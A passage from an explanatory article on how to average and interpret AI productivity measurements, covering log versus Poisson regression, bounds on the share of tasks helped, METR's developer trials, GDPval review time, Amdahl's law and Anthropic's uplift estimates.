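Sonnet leads on average time saved, and Opus leads on the geometric mean of the speedups. Three of Opus's runs count as failures because the provider's safety system stopped them, and on its other 29 tasks Opus saved an average of 65.6% of the time. A failure greatly lowers the average time saved, and very large speedups on other tasks can't make up for it, because going from a 10-fold to a 100-fold speedup raises the time saved on a task only from 90% to 99%. In the geometric mean, that improvement counts as much as going from no speedup to a 10-fold one. With one scored run per task, the small gap between geometric means of 3.83 and 3.94 is weak evidence that Opus is better.

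### What a regression on log time estimates

Software can run on the same input with and without a change, so every task has its own ratio. In most trials with people, each task is done only once, either with AI or without it. If tasks are randomly assigned to the two conditions, the ratio of means is still easy to estimate by dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it.

The geometric mean ratio can also be estimated from the average log times with and without AI, because the average of the differences between log times equals the difference between the average log times. The mean of ratios can't be estimated from separate averages in this way. A regression of log time on a dummy variable for AI estimates the difference in average log times, and it can adjust for other variables, such as how long each task was expected to take.

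The effect estimated by a log regression can differ from the change in total hours, although researchers often treat the two as the same. Suppose every task takes 60 minutes without AI, and with AI half take 30 minutes and half take 120. The average log time is the same in both groups, so the regression estimates no effect. But the average time rises from 60 minutes to 75, so the work takes 25% more hours.

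The two ratios agree if AI multiplies the whole distribution of times by a single factor, leaving its shape alone. When the log times in each group follow a bell curve, there is an exact formula:

ratio of means = geometric mean ratio × e^((s₁² − s₀²)/2)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the log times with and without AI. If they are equal, the last factor is 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5 without AI and 0.8 with it, the ratio of means is 21.5% higher than the geometric mean ratio. In Lijo's invented population, AI helps most on long tasks, which reduces the variance of the log times from 1 to 0.58 and makes the factor 0.81. As a result, AIRaises the geometric mean time by 10.5% but lowers the arithmetic mean time by 10.4%. The standard deviations also differ in METR's trial of experienced developers, but by less.

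### Poisson regression as the economists' alternative

Economists faced this problem in studying international trade. The gravity equation predicts the trade between two countries by multiplying powers of their economies' sizes and of the distance between them. Economists usually fitted it by taking logarithms and running an ordinary regression. In *The Log of Gravity* (2006), Santos Silva and Tenreyro showed that this method gives misleading answers about average trade when the spread around the prediction varies with the explanatory variables. They proposed using Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood (PPML) instead.

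Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood (PPML) models the average time in an AI trial as e^(a + b × AI), where AI is 1 for tasks done with AI and 0 for the rest. Researchers can add terms to adjust for other variables. The model is fitted to untransformed times, so that the errors in minutes sum to zero over all tasks and also over the tasks done with AI. With no other variables, its prediction for each group is therefore that group's average time, and e^b is exactly the ratio of means. An ordinary log regression makes the errors in log time sum to zero instead, so it gives the ratio of geometric means.

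PPML uses the equations of Poisson regression, a technique for counts, but the data needn't be counts or follow a Poisson distribution. The estimates approach the true values in large samples as long as the formula for the average is right. The standard errors need a separate correction because times rarely vary in the way the Poisson distribution implies. Unlike a log regression, PPML also works when some outcomes are zero.

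Santos Silva and Tenreyro tested the two methods on simulated datasets of 1,000 observations, with 10,000 repetitions. One variable was a dummy with a true coefficient of 1.

| Variance of the outcome | Average error, log regression | Average error, PPML |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | +0.356 | 0.000 |
| Proportional to the mean | +0.200 | 0.000 |
| Proportional to the mean squared | 0.000 | −0.002 |
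| Also dependent on the dummy | −0.125 | −0.006 |

The last row is closest to a trial in which AI makes times more variable. Its true ratio is e^1, or 2.72, and a typical log regression gives 2.40. On real trade data, the log regression implied that a shared colonial history practically doubles trade between two countries, while the effect was not significant under PPML.

In the third row, the log regression is right, and its standard error for the dummy's coefficient is about half of PPML's (0.064 against 0.130), so PPML would need roughly four times as many observations to be as precise. This is a serious drawback for AI trials, which often have few participants and a handful of very long tasks.

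In a later review, *The Log of Gravity at 15*, Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2021) accept that the error is small in many applications, but they consider the log regression hard to justify now that PPML is easy to use. They also note that when all outcomes are positive, the log regression can be understood as correctly estimating effects on the geometric mean, which can have the opposite sign from effects on the ordinary mean. So a researcher has reason to switch to PPML if they want to know about total hours rather than the geometric mean ratio.

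### Why a trial can't show which tasks AI helped

A trial in which each task is done only once, either with or without AI, can't show on what share of tasks AI saved time, however large the trial is. Suppose half the tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 4, while with AI half take 1 hour and half take 3. AI might cut the 2-hour tasks to 1 hour and the 4-hour tasks to 3, which would save time on every task. Or it might cut the 4-hour tasks to 1 hour and lengthen the 2-hour tasks to 3, which would save time on only half the tasks. The trial's data fit both possibilities.

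| | 2 hours becomes 1, and 4 becomes 3 | 2 hours becomes 3, and 4 becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks helped | 100% | 50% |
| Mean of ratios | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Geometric mean ratio | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ratio of means | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The geometric mean ratio and the ratio of means don't depend on how the tasks are paired, so the trial can estimate them, but the mean of ratios and the share of tasks helped do. Doing each task twice doesn't fully solve this problem, because a person who repeats a task has already learned how to do it. In the CORE-Bench trial, Nadgir and colleagues avoided this learning effect by giving each paper to different people with and without the agent, but any one paper's ratio then mixes the agent's effect with the difference between researchers.

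The data do set a lower bound on the share of tasks that AI speeds up. If 70% of tasks finish within an hour with AI and only 40% do without it, AI must have cut the time for at least 30% of tasks from over an hour to an hour or less. The same reasoning works for any cut-off, and the cut-off with the largest gap between the two shares gives the best bound. Let F₁(y) be the share of tasks that finish within time y with AI, and F₀(y) the share without.

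- Smallest possible share helped: the largest value of F₁(y) − F₀(y), or 0 if that is never positive
- Largest possible share helped: 1 minus the largest value of F₀(y) − F₁(y), or 1 if that is never positive

These are called Makarov bounds, after G. D. Makarov, who studied sums of random quantities whose separate distributions are known. According to *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), Heckman, Smith and Clements later connected this work to how treatment effects vary between individuals. For the tasks in the table, the bounds are 50% and 100%.

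The bounds can be very wide. If ten tasks take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 hours in both groups, every average shows zero effect. But AI might have shortened nine of the tasks by an hour each and lengthened the 1-hour task to 10 hours. It might also have lengthened nine by an hour each and shortened the 10-hour task to 1 hour, or changed nothing. A trial can therefore show no average effect even if AI helped on most tasks.

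*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people commonly and wrongly suppose that a randomised trial reveals the probability of benefit. One source of confusion is a similar quantity that a trial can estimate, the chance that a random task done with AI takes less time than a different random task done without it. In the example with four durations, that chance is 75% under both pairings, although the share of tasks helped is 100% under one and 50% under the other. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla (2022), in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment*, stress that the two quantities are not generally the same. To show how an average can mislead about individuals, they also describe a made-up treatment that has a positive average effect but helps only 49.75% of people.

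Researchers can sometimes narrow the bounds by calculating them separately for groups of similar tasks, such as those expected to take about the same time, and then combining the results. They can also assume that tasks that take longer without AI tend to take longer with it. This is often plausible and would count against the pairing in which 4 hours becomes 1 and 2 hours becomes 3. But the trial's data can't confirm the assumption, and it could fail if AI helps most with long, routine tasks and slows down short ones.

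## Did AI make experienced developers take 19%, 24% or 34% more time?

All three figures come from one trial that METR ran in early 2025. The 19% is an adjusted estimate of the geometric mean ratio, and the 24% is an adjusted estimate of the ratio of mean times. The 34% is also a ratio of mean times, but it is not adjusted for how hard the tasks were.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.

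The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times, including time spent on fixes after another developer's review. They could ignore the AI, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks that allowed it.

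Tasks took 2.0 hours on average. Together with the 34%, this implies roughly 100 minutes per task without AI and 135 with it.

### From a coefficient of 0.17 to "19% more time"

METR's main estimate comes from a regression on log time:

ln(T) = a + b × AI + d × ln(F) + error

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast is a measure of difficulty. Developers gave it before the coin flip, so the flip can't have affected it. It also predicts the actual times fairly well (correlation about 0.6), so including it removes a lot of noise.

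METR later published the data. Lijo ran the same regression and found that developers took 18.8% more time with AI, which corresponds to a coefficient b of 0.172 with a standard error of 0.080. The 95% interval for b is about 0.016 to 0.329, which converts to METR's published range of 2% to 39% more time.

The paper calls this a "slowdown" of 19%. It acknowledges in a footnote that this is "a mild abuse of language", because speedup and slowdown refer to rates and the paper reports the change in time. The developers' speed was 16% lower.

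The same step also changes the scale in a less visible way. Becker and colleagues define their target as a ratio of means, but a log regression estimates a ratio of geometric means. They equate the two in an appendix by assuming that the error term is independent of whether AI was allowed, which means that AI shifts the log times without changing their spread.

The optimisation researcher Ben Recht objected to this assumption in *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025), published the day after the trial came out. He complains that the model gives every developer the same proportional effect and every task the same amount of random variation. He would rather see just the means and standard deviations of the two groups. Differences between developers matter less than they seem to, because random assignment still lets the regression estimate an average effect on log time. The assumption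 of equal variation does matter for any claim about total hours. But the plain means Recht prefers give the 34% figure, which includes an accidental difference in difficulty between the two groups.

Recht also points out that developers chose the order of their tasks, so tiredness or practice could have affected the times. METR found a similar slowdown after excluding up to the first eight AI tasks per developer, which counts against a simple practice effect. METR couldn't rule out other order effects, and changing the scale wouldn't remove them.

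### What developers and experts expected

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. METR's main chart shows these beliefs alongside the experts' forecasts and the measured result, all as percentage changes in time. But people gave their answers in different forms, and METR averaged those answers in different ways.

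| Figure | What people reported | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast: 24% less time | Time with and without AI, for each task | Ratio of means |
| Developers' later belief: 20% less time | One speed ratio per developer | Mean of ratios, weighted by number of tasks |
| Experts' forecasts: 38% and 39% less time | One speed ratio per expert | Mean, after conversion to time |
| Result: 19% more time | Time spent on each task | Geometric mean ratio, adjusted |

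The exit survey asked how much AI had changed the *time* developers needed, but told them to enter 2 if they had worked "2x faster" and 0.5 if "2x slower". A developer who believed AI had cut their time by 20% would therefore enter 1.25. The appendix doesn't specify whether METR converted the answers to time before or after averaging them. Converting them afterwards makes AI look better, but only slightly if the answers are close together.

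The experts were 34 economists and 54 machine-learning researchers. METR asked them for the average time without AI divided by the average time with it, which is a speed ratio. Their median answers were 1.6 and 1.5, and individual answers ranged from 0.55 to 9. Most stood to earn up to $50, according to this rule:

payment = $50 × (1 − (true ratio − forecast)²), or nothing if that is negative

This rule penalizes optimistic forecasts more than pessimistic ones. If AI had made no difference, an expert who forecast a doubling of speed would have earned nothing, while one who forecast a halving would have earned $37.50, although their errors are equal in log points. If the true speed ratio was 0.84, which corresponds to 19% more time, a forecast of doubled speed also earned nothing. That forecast would have earned $26 if METR had applied the same rule to the time ratio.

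Converting the forecasts to time also makes uncertain experts look more optimistic than they are. Suppose an expert thinks speed is equally likely to stay the same or double. The forecast with the highest expected payment is 1.5, which METR would convert to 33% less time. But the two possible time ratios are 1 and 0.5, so the expert expects 25% less time. METR acknowledges in a footnote that the two expectations need not match. The distortion is probably modest. If an expert's beliefs about the log-ratio follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, an expected saving of 32% would appear as 38%, and the experts would have been badly wrong with either figure.

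How wrong everyone was can itself be stated on several scales. This table compares each belief with the measured 19%.

| Belief | Gap in time, percentage points | Gap as a ratio | Gap in log points | Gap in speed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers afterwards (20% less time) | 39 | 1.49 | 40 | 41 |
| Developers beforehand (24% less) | 43 | 1.57 | 45 | 48 |
| Machine-learning experts (38% less) | 57 | 1.92 | 65 | 77 |
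| Economists (39% less) | 58 | 1.95 | 67 | 80 |

The ratio is the easiest scale to interpret. Tasks with AI took about 1.5 times as long as they would have if the developers' later belief had been right, and nearly twice as long as they would have if the economists' forecast had been right. The four groups rank in the same order on every scale, but the relative size of their errors changes. The economists' error is 1.5 times the developers' later error in percentage points of time, and almost twice as large in percentage points of speed.

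The evidence for this gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. METR (2025) explains that one end of the trial's interval is close to zero, while the whole interval is far from what people believed. Even if AI added only 2% to the time, tasks would still have taken about 1.27 times as long as the developers thought afterwards. For this reason, METR considered using "Developers Overestimate Speedup" as its chart's headline, but decided that this would give too little weight to the slowdown it had measured.

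### Four estimates from the same 246 tasks

METR's 19% and 34% differ both in which average is used and in whether the estimate is adjusted for the developers' forecasts. Lijo's re-analysis separates these two choices. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Change in time with AI | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | +18.8% (−0.2% to +41.6%) | +23.0% (+0.8% to +50.0%) |
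| Ratio of means | +24.0% (+0.4% to +53.2%) | +33.7% (+8.7% to +64.4%) |

The adjustment corrects for chance differences between the tasks randomly assigned to each group. Developers had forecast that, without AI, the tasks in the AI group would take 116 minutes on average and the others 106. A difference of that size is unsurprising with 246 tasks, but it makes the slowdown from AI look larger than it was. The adjusted and unadjusted methods would agree on average over many repeated trials, but in this one the adjusted estimates of 19% and 24% are more believable than the unadjusted 34%.

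Whether to use 19% or 24% depends on whether the question is about the typical proportional change in time on a task (19%) or the change in total hours (24%). Lijo estimated the 24% figure with Poisson regression.

Most of the gap between 19% and 24% comes from times being more spread out with AI. After the adjustment for forecasts, the standard deviation of log time was 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without. If log times are normally distributed, the ratio of means is larger than the geometric mean ratio by a factor of e^((0.66² − 0.60²)/2), or 1.039. Multiplying the geometric mean ratio of 1.188 by 1.039 gives 1.234, so the extra spread alone raises the estimate from 19% to about 23%.

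The two averages could also differ if AI's effect depended on a task's expected length, but Lijo found little sign of that. The extra spread may be due to chance too, since the standard deviations, 0.66 across 136 tasks and 0.60 across 110, are only about one standard error apart. Both 19% and 24% therefore describe what happened in the trial, but the trial is weak evidence that AI affects total hours more than it affects time on the typical task.

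To check whether its result depended on the method, METR tried four alternative estimators, which Becker and colleagues describe as giving similar results. Three were log regressions with different control variables, or none, so they also estimate the geometric mean ratio. The fourth changed both the type of average and the adjustment, because it was the unadjusted ratio of arithmetic mean times. None gives an adjusted ratio of arithmetic means, so a reader of the paper could not tell how much of the gap between 19% and 34% came from each change.

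That distance is 11.8 log points. How much of it comes from switching to the ratio of means and how much from dropping the adjustment depends on which is done first. The switch accounts for 4.3 log points if it comes first and 8.3 if it comes second.

Some of METR's decisions about the data changed the result by similar amounts. About 12% of the tasks never went through review, so METR had to estimate how long developers would have spent on fixes afterwards. Two deliberately extreme assumptions about those times gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. Using screen recordings instead of developers' own reports to measure time changed the slowdown only from 24% to 25% on the same tasks.

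Lijo uses the Makarov bounds to calculate that AI may have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, before allowing for sampling error. METR's estimate that 75% of the developers took longer with AI is compatible with this whole range, because the estimate averages over each developer's tasks. The developers had some sense of where AI would help, as METR found no slowdown on tasks where they forecast savings of a third or more.

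### Does the interval include zero?

METR's interval for the 19% increase in time starts at +2%, which excludes "no effect", while Lijo's starts at −0.2% and just includes it. Both use the same regression and data but allow for the small number of developers in different ways.

Lijo repeats the estimate with one developer left out at a time and measures how much it changes. This method, called a jackknife, gives a standard error of about 0.082, close to METR's 0.080. Lijo's interval extends 2.13 standard errors on each side of the estimate, the usual multiplier for 16 independent groups, while METR used 1.96. The larger multiplier accounts for most of the difference in width between the two intervals.

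A simulation by Lijo gives the jackknife some support. It used 1,000 artificial trials, each with 16 workers, 15 tasks per worker and an AI effect that varied between workers. Nominal 95% intervals from the jackknife contained the true ratio of means in 95% of trials, compared with 88% for intervals from resampling individual tasks and 91% for intervals from resampling whole workers. METR's appendix also reports several alternative intervals. One of these, from resampling developers and then tasks within developers, is somewhat wider than the published interval.

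The difference between +2% and −0.2% matters little, because both intervals make a large time saving unlikely for these developers and tasks, and both are compatible with almost no effect. The trial was also small for the effect it found. Lijo calculates that it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true change was about 25% or more, and that reliably detecting a 10% increase in time would require around 1,350 tasks.

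None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that AI has different effects on other developers, projects or tools. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* tries to include it by assuming that AI's effects vary between settings about as much as effects in medical and economic trials do. Its headline range for the average effect across settings is from 55% less time to 193% more, and it puts the probability of an average slowdown between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. Because there is only one trial to analyse, the assumed variation largely determines the width of the range. The calculation shows how little a single trial can establish about other settings, but its probabilities deserve little weight.

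In log points, that range runs from −80 to +107, so it is much less heavily tilted towards a slowdown than it looks in percentages.

### "A speedup of −18%"

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves. The trial included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

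The minus signs mean less time, so these results favour AI. But METR had previously used a negative "speedup" to mean more time. Its instructions to the expert forecasters in the first trial described tasks taking *twice* the time as a "-50% speedup", because the percentage there referred to speed. By that definition, a speedup of −18% would mean 22% more time, an ambiguity that "18% less time" avoids.

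The interval for the returning developers also looks lopsided, extending 20 percentage points below the estimate and 27 above it. This is because METR calculates its intervals on the log scale, where they are symmetric, and then converts the endpoints to percentages.

| Scale | End most favourable to AI | Estimate | End least favourable to AI | Distances from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time | −38% | −18% | +9% | 20 and 27 points |
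| Log points of time | −48 | −20 | +9 | 28 and 28 |
| Change in speed | +61% | +22% | −8% | 39 and 30 points |

The longer side of the interval points towards harm from AI when the effect is expressed as a change in time, but towards benefit when it is expressed as a change in speed, so readers shouldn't infer from the interval's shape that the truth is more likely to lie on one side. Writing the interval for time as "−18%, plus or minus 23 points" would also be wrong, because that range runs from −41% to +5% and leaves out some of the increases in time that the data allow.

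The intervals for returning and new developers both include zero, and the two results are only about one standard error apart on the log scale. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that returning developers benefited more.

For the returning developers in the second trial, Lijo estimates 18% less time with AI from the log regression and 25% less from Poisson regression. Switching to the ratio of means therefore made AI look better in this trial, whereas it made AI look worse in the first. Lijo counts nine returning developers in this analysis and draws no further conclusion from so few people.

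*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the full dataset and found a 6% speedup overall. The post now opens with a note that its author had to correct the exponentiation of the estimates. Without exponentiation, the overall speedup would still appear as 6%, but the largest estimated saving for any one developer would be 29% instead of 25%.

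### Tasks that developers kept out of the trial

METR considers its second trial an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping developers, mainly because of which developers and tasks were included rather than the scale used. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

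Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, because the people and tasks missing from the trial are those AI would help most. It also believes AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with developers and calls the trial's data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

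Selection can affect the averages by very different amounts. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Imagine that this developer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours with or without AI. If the developer submits only the nine, every average shows no effect. If the developer submits all ten, the results are:

| Average | Change in time with all ten tasks |
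|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | −9% |
| Geometric mean ratio | −21% |
| Ratio of means | −47% |

The ratio of means changes most because the missing task accounts for more than half of the unaided hours. So although this average best describes total hours, it is also the most vulnerable to developers holding back long tasks on which AI helps a lot. Reanalysing the submitted tasks on another scale can't recover the missing information.

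TFD roughly estimated how large the effect of selection might be. The measured speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. If half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall speedup would rise from 6% to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI and doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess. Still, the estimate suggests that selection could matter more than the choice between a log regression and Poisson regression, which moved the returning developers' result from 18% to 25%.

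To get better data, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them submit their own. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, though some developers might still refuse to work without AI. METR could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none, but it expects that this would make refusals more common and the estimates less precise.

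## How much of a speedup on tasks becomes a gain in output?

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and four hours on everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the whole day's work takes 4.4 hours. The speed ratio is 10 for the coding but only 1.82 for the day's work. The ratio for the day's work could never exceed 2, because the other four hours would remain even if the coding took no time at all.

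Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl. If AI speeds up a share f of the working time by a factor s, then:

overall speed ratio = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, the ratio approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − f).

| Share of time that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
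| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

If AI speeds up half of the work, raising the speedup on that half from tenfold to a hundredfold increases overall speed by only 9%. Extending the tenfold speedup from 50% to 90% of the work nearly triples overall speed.

### From "100x faster" to 1.12x

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that leading AI models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts", as Lijo quotes it. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the figure, but added that it counts only the time the model runs and what OpenAI charges for it. The figure therefore excludes the time someone still has to spend checking the result.

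The paper behind the announcement does include the time spent checking the model's work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts then graded the models' results on 220 of these tasks against a human expert's, without being told which was which. Experts reported spending an average of 404 minutes on a task. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, making it 90 times as fast, and graders preferred its work to the human's 39% of the time. Graders took 109 minutes to assess a piece of work.

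Patwardhan and colleagues use these figures to calculate how long an expert would take with GPT-5's help. If the expert asks for one draft, reviews it and redoes the whole task when the draft isn't good enough, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, for a speed ratio of 1.12. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, each round takes 113.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time, so the average time is 291 minutes and the speed ratio is 1.39.

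| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed ratio, model's time only | Speed ratio, one draft | Speed ratio, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Including review time reverses the ranking. GPT-4o is the fastest of the four models, but an expert who kept asking it for new drafts would take more than twice as long as one who worked alone.

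The figures of 1.12 and 1.39 are probably too low for GPT-5, because they are calculated as if every draft that lost to the expert's were worthless. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". The figures also don't allow for people getting better at prompting or reviewing. On the other hand, they don't allow for errors that reviewers miss or for the harm from serious mistakes. The experts called about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic.

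Lijo avoids guessing how much repair a bad draft needs. If every draft needs review but none needs repair, a task takes 113.5 minutes, so GPT-5's speed ratio can't exceed 3.56. A model that drafted instantly could reach 404/109, or about 3.7, at most. This is Amdahl's law again, because AI doesn't speed up the review. A better model would bring the result closer to this limit. If experts preferred the model's work 90% of the time, the one-draft formula would give 2.6. To get past 3.7, experts would have to review faster or stop reviewing some of the work.

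### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Amdahl's law also assumes that people do the same tasks with AI as without it. In practice they tend to do more of whatever has become quick. In a May 2026 note, METR therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that a typical pre-AI workload takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the workload that people choose once they have AI.
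- Uplift in value is the value of what people produce with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before.

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day. Documents and pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) each take an hour to write. AI halves the time for pull requests but doesn't change the time for documents. The engineer still spends four hours a day on each kind of work.

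| Workload | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | +33% |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | +50% |

The uplift in value depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth. METR supposes that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. If documents stay at 4 and pull requests rise from 4 to 8, value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

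The gain in value has to fall between the other two. With AI, the old tasks take six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of each. That would raise value by 33%, and a better mix of tasks might raise it further. Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two-thirds of each and produced at least two-thirds of the new value. AI therefore can't have raised the total by more than 50%.

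Economists know this result from measuring inflation. When a good becomes cheaper, people buy more of it. A measure based on the goods they used to buy therefore understates their gain, and one based on the goods they buy now overstates it. METR's version uses hours instead of money and credits the inequalities to 1924 work by Konüs.

The gap between the measures widens as AI's effects become more uneven. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. All six figures follow from three formulas. In these, f is again the share of time spent on the work that AI speeds up, and s is the speed ratio for that work.

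| Measure | Formula for the ratio | f = 50%, s = 2 | f = 50%, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) | +33% | +67% |
| Value | s^f | +41% | +124% |
| New tasks | (1 − f) + f × s | +50% | +200% |

The formula for old tasks is Amdahl's law. When f is 50%, the three results are the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of the two speed ratios, 1 and s, so the right average depends on which tasks people do. The formula for value holds only if people keep dividing their time in the same way, as METR's square-root function implies.

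The ordering itself holds under weaker assumptions. People must know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to produce the most value, and doing twice as much of everything must be worth twice as much.

METR admits that these assumptions can fail badly enough to reverse the inequalities. People act on how much they think AI helps, and METR's own developers misjudged that. People may also use AI on a task now to learn how to use it later. How to divide a day's work into tasks is also partly a matter of opinion.

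METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". These tasks can make uplift on new tasks almost meaningless. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. The academic's work becomes 3.9 times as valuable only if the website is worth about three weeks of their usual work.

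### From 80% less time to 1.8% a year

In 2025 Anthropic estimated how much its Claude models could raise productivity across the US economy. It took 100,000 conversations from its chatbot and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude. The average time saving was 80%, which is a speed ratio of 5. Anthropic's summary describes this as "speeds up individual tasks by about 80%", which a reader could take to mean a speed ratio of 1.8.

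From this, Anthropic calculated that US labour productivity could grow by an extra 1.8% a year for ten years. METR condenses the calculation into one line. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation does, when each task counts in proportion to wages. The gain is then:

0.11 × ln(5) = 0.177

That is 17.7 log points, or about 1.8 a year over ten years. In ordinary percentages, the total gain is 19%.

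The logarithm comes from applying a rule for small improvements many times. According to Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, a 1% improvement in a task that accounts for 11% of costs raises total output by about 0.11%. A fivefold speedup equals about 162 successive 1% improvements. If the task's share of costs stays at 11% throughout, each improvement adds 0.11%, and together they raise output by 19%.

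The share stays constant only if people do five times as much of a task once it takes a fifth of the time. The value formula above makes the same assumption, and it gives 5^0.11 ≈ 1.19, a gain of 19%. If people did no more of the task than before, Amdahl's law would give a gain of about 10%. The formula for new tasks would give 44%.

METR would normally expect Anthropic's method to understate the gain, because it weights tasks by how people worked before AI, but METR thinks the estimate is too high. O*NET tasks are broad, and one covers preparing invoices, reports, memos and other documents. Claude might write a memo from supplied material in a fifth of the usual time without speeding up the rest of that task. People bring Claude the jobs where it helps most, and they take on more of those jobs because they have become quick. If the fivefold speedup applied to only a quarter of the old work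 in each category, the total gain would fall from 19% to 4.5%. METR points out that, with enough of this substitution, any speedup on the observed tasks could come with almost no gain in value.

Anthropic acknowledges that people use Claude where they expect it to be useful, and that it couldn't see the time they spent checking or finishing the work after a conversation. It also notes that randomised trials have mostly found smaller time savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and sometimes none. The logarithm makes the total gain sensitive to the size of the saving. If the true saving were 40% instead of 80%, the total gain would be 5.8%, less than a third of the original estimate.

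The calculation also assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI doesn't improve in that time. AI has already improved a lot, so the 1.8% is a poor forecast. It estimates what the AI of 2025 might have done if its effects in chatbot conversations had carried over to the rest of people's work.

### What Anthropic's staff report

AI companies watch especially for uplift in their own research, because AI that speeds up AI research could help speed up its own improvement. Anthropic reports its staff's estimates of this uplift in system cards, the documents it publishes about the abilities and risks of new models.

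In an Anthropic survey, 16 technical staff estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. As ratios, these are 1.3 to 8, with a mean of 2.52 and a median of 2. Much of the gap between the mean and the median comes from the single highest answer, without which the mean would be 115%.

For Claude Mythos Preview, its next major model, Anthropic gives a different average, a geometric mean of "on the order of 4×" for staff's estimates of their productivity compared with having no AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal poll of 130 research staff in which the median was about 4×. Both can be true, because the median and the geometric mean are equal when answers are spread symmetrically on a log scale.

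The difference between this 4 and the 2.52 for Opus 4.6 does not show that uplift rose by 59%. The 2.52 is an ordinary mean, which is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same answers. The surveys also covered different groups of staff. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users in the Opus 4.6 survey, and had got higher answers from earlier surveys of heavy users.

To see how much the choice of average can matter, suppose four people report ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4, and a fifth reports either 20 or 100.

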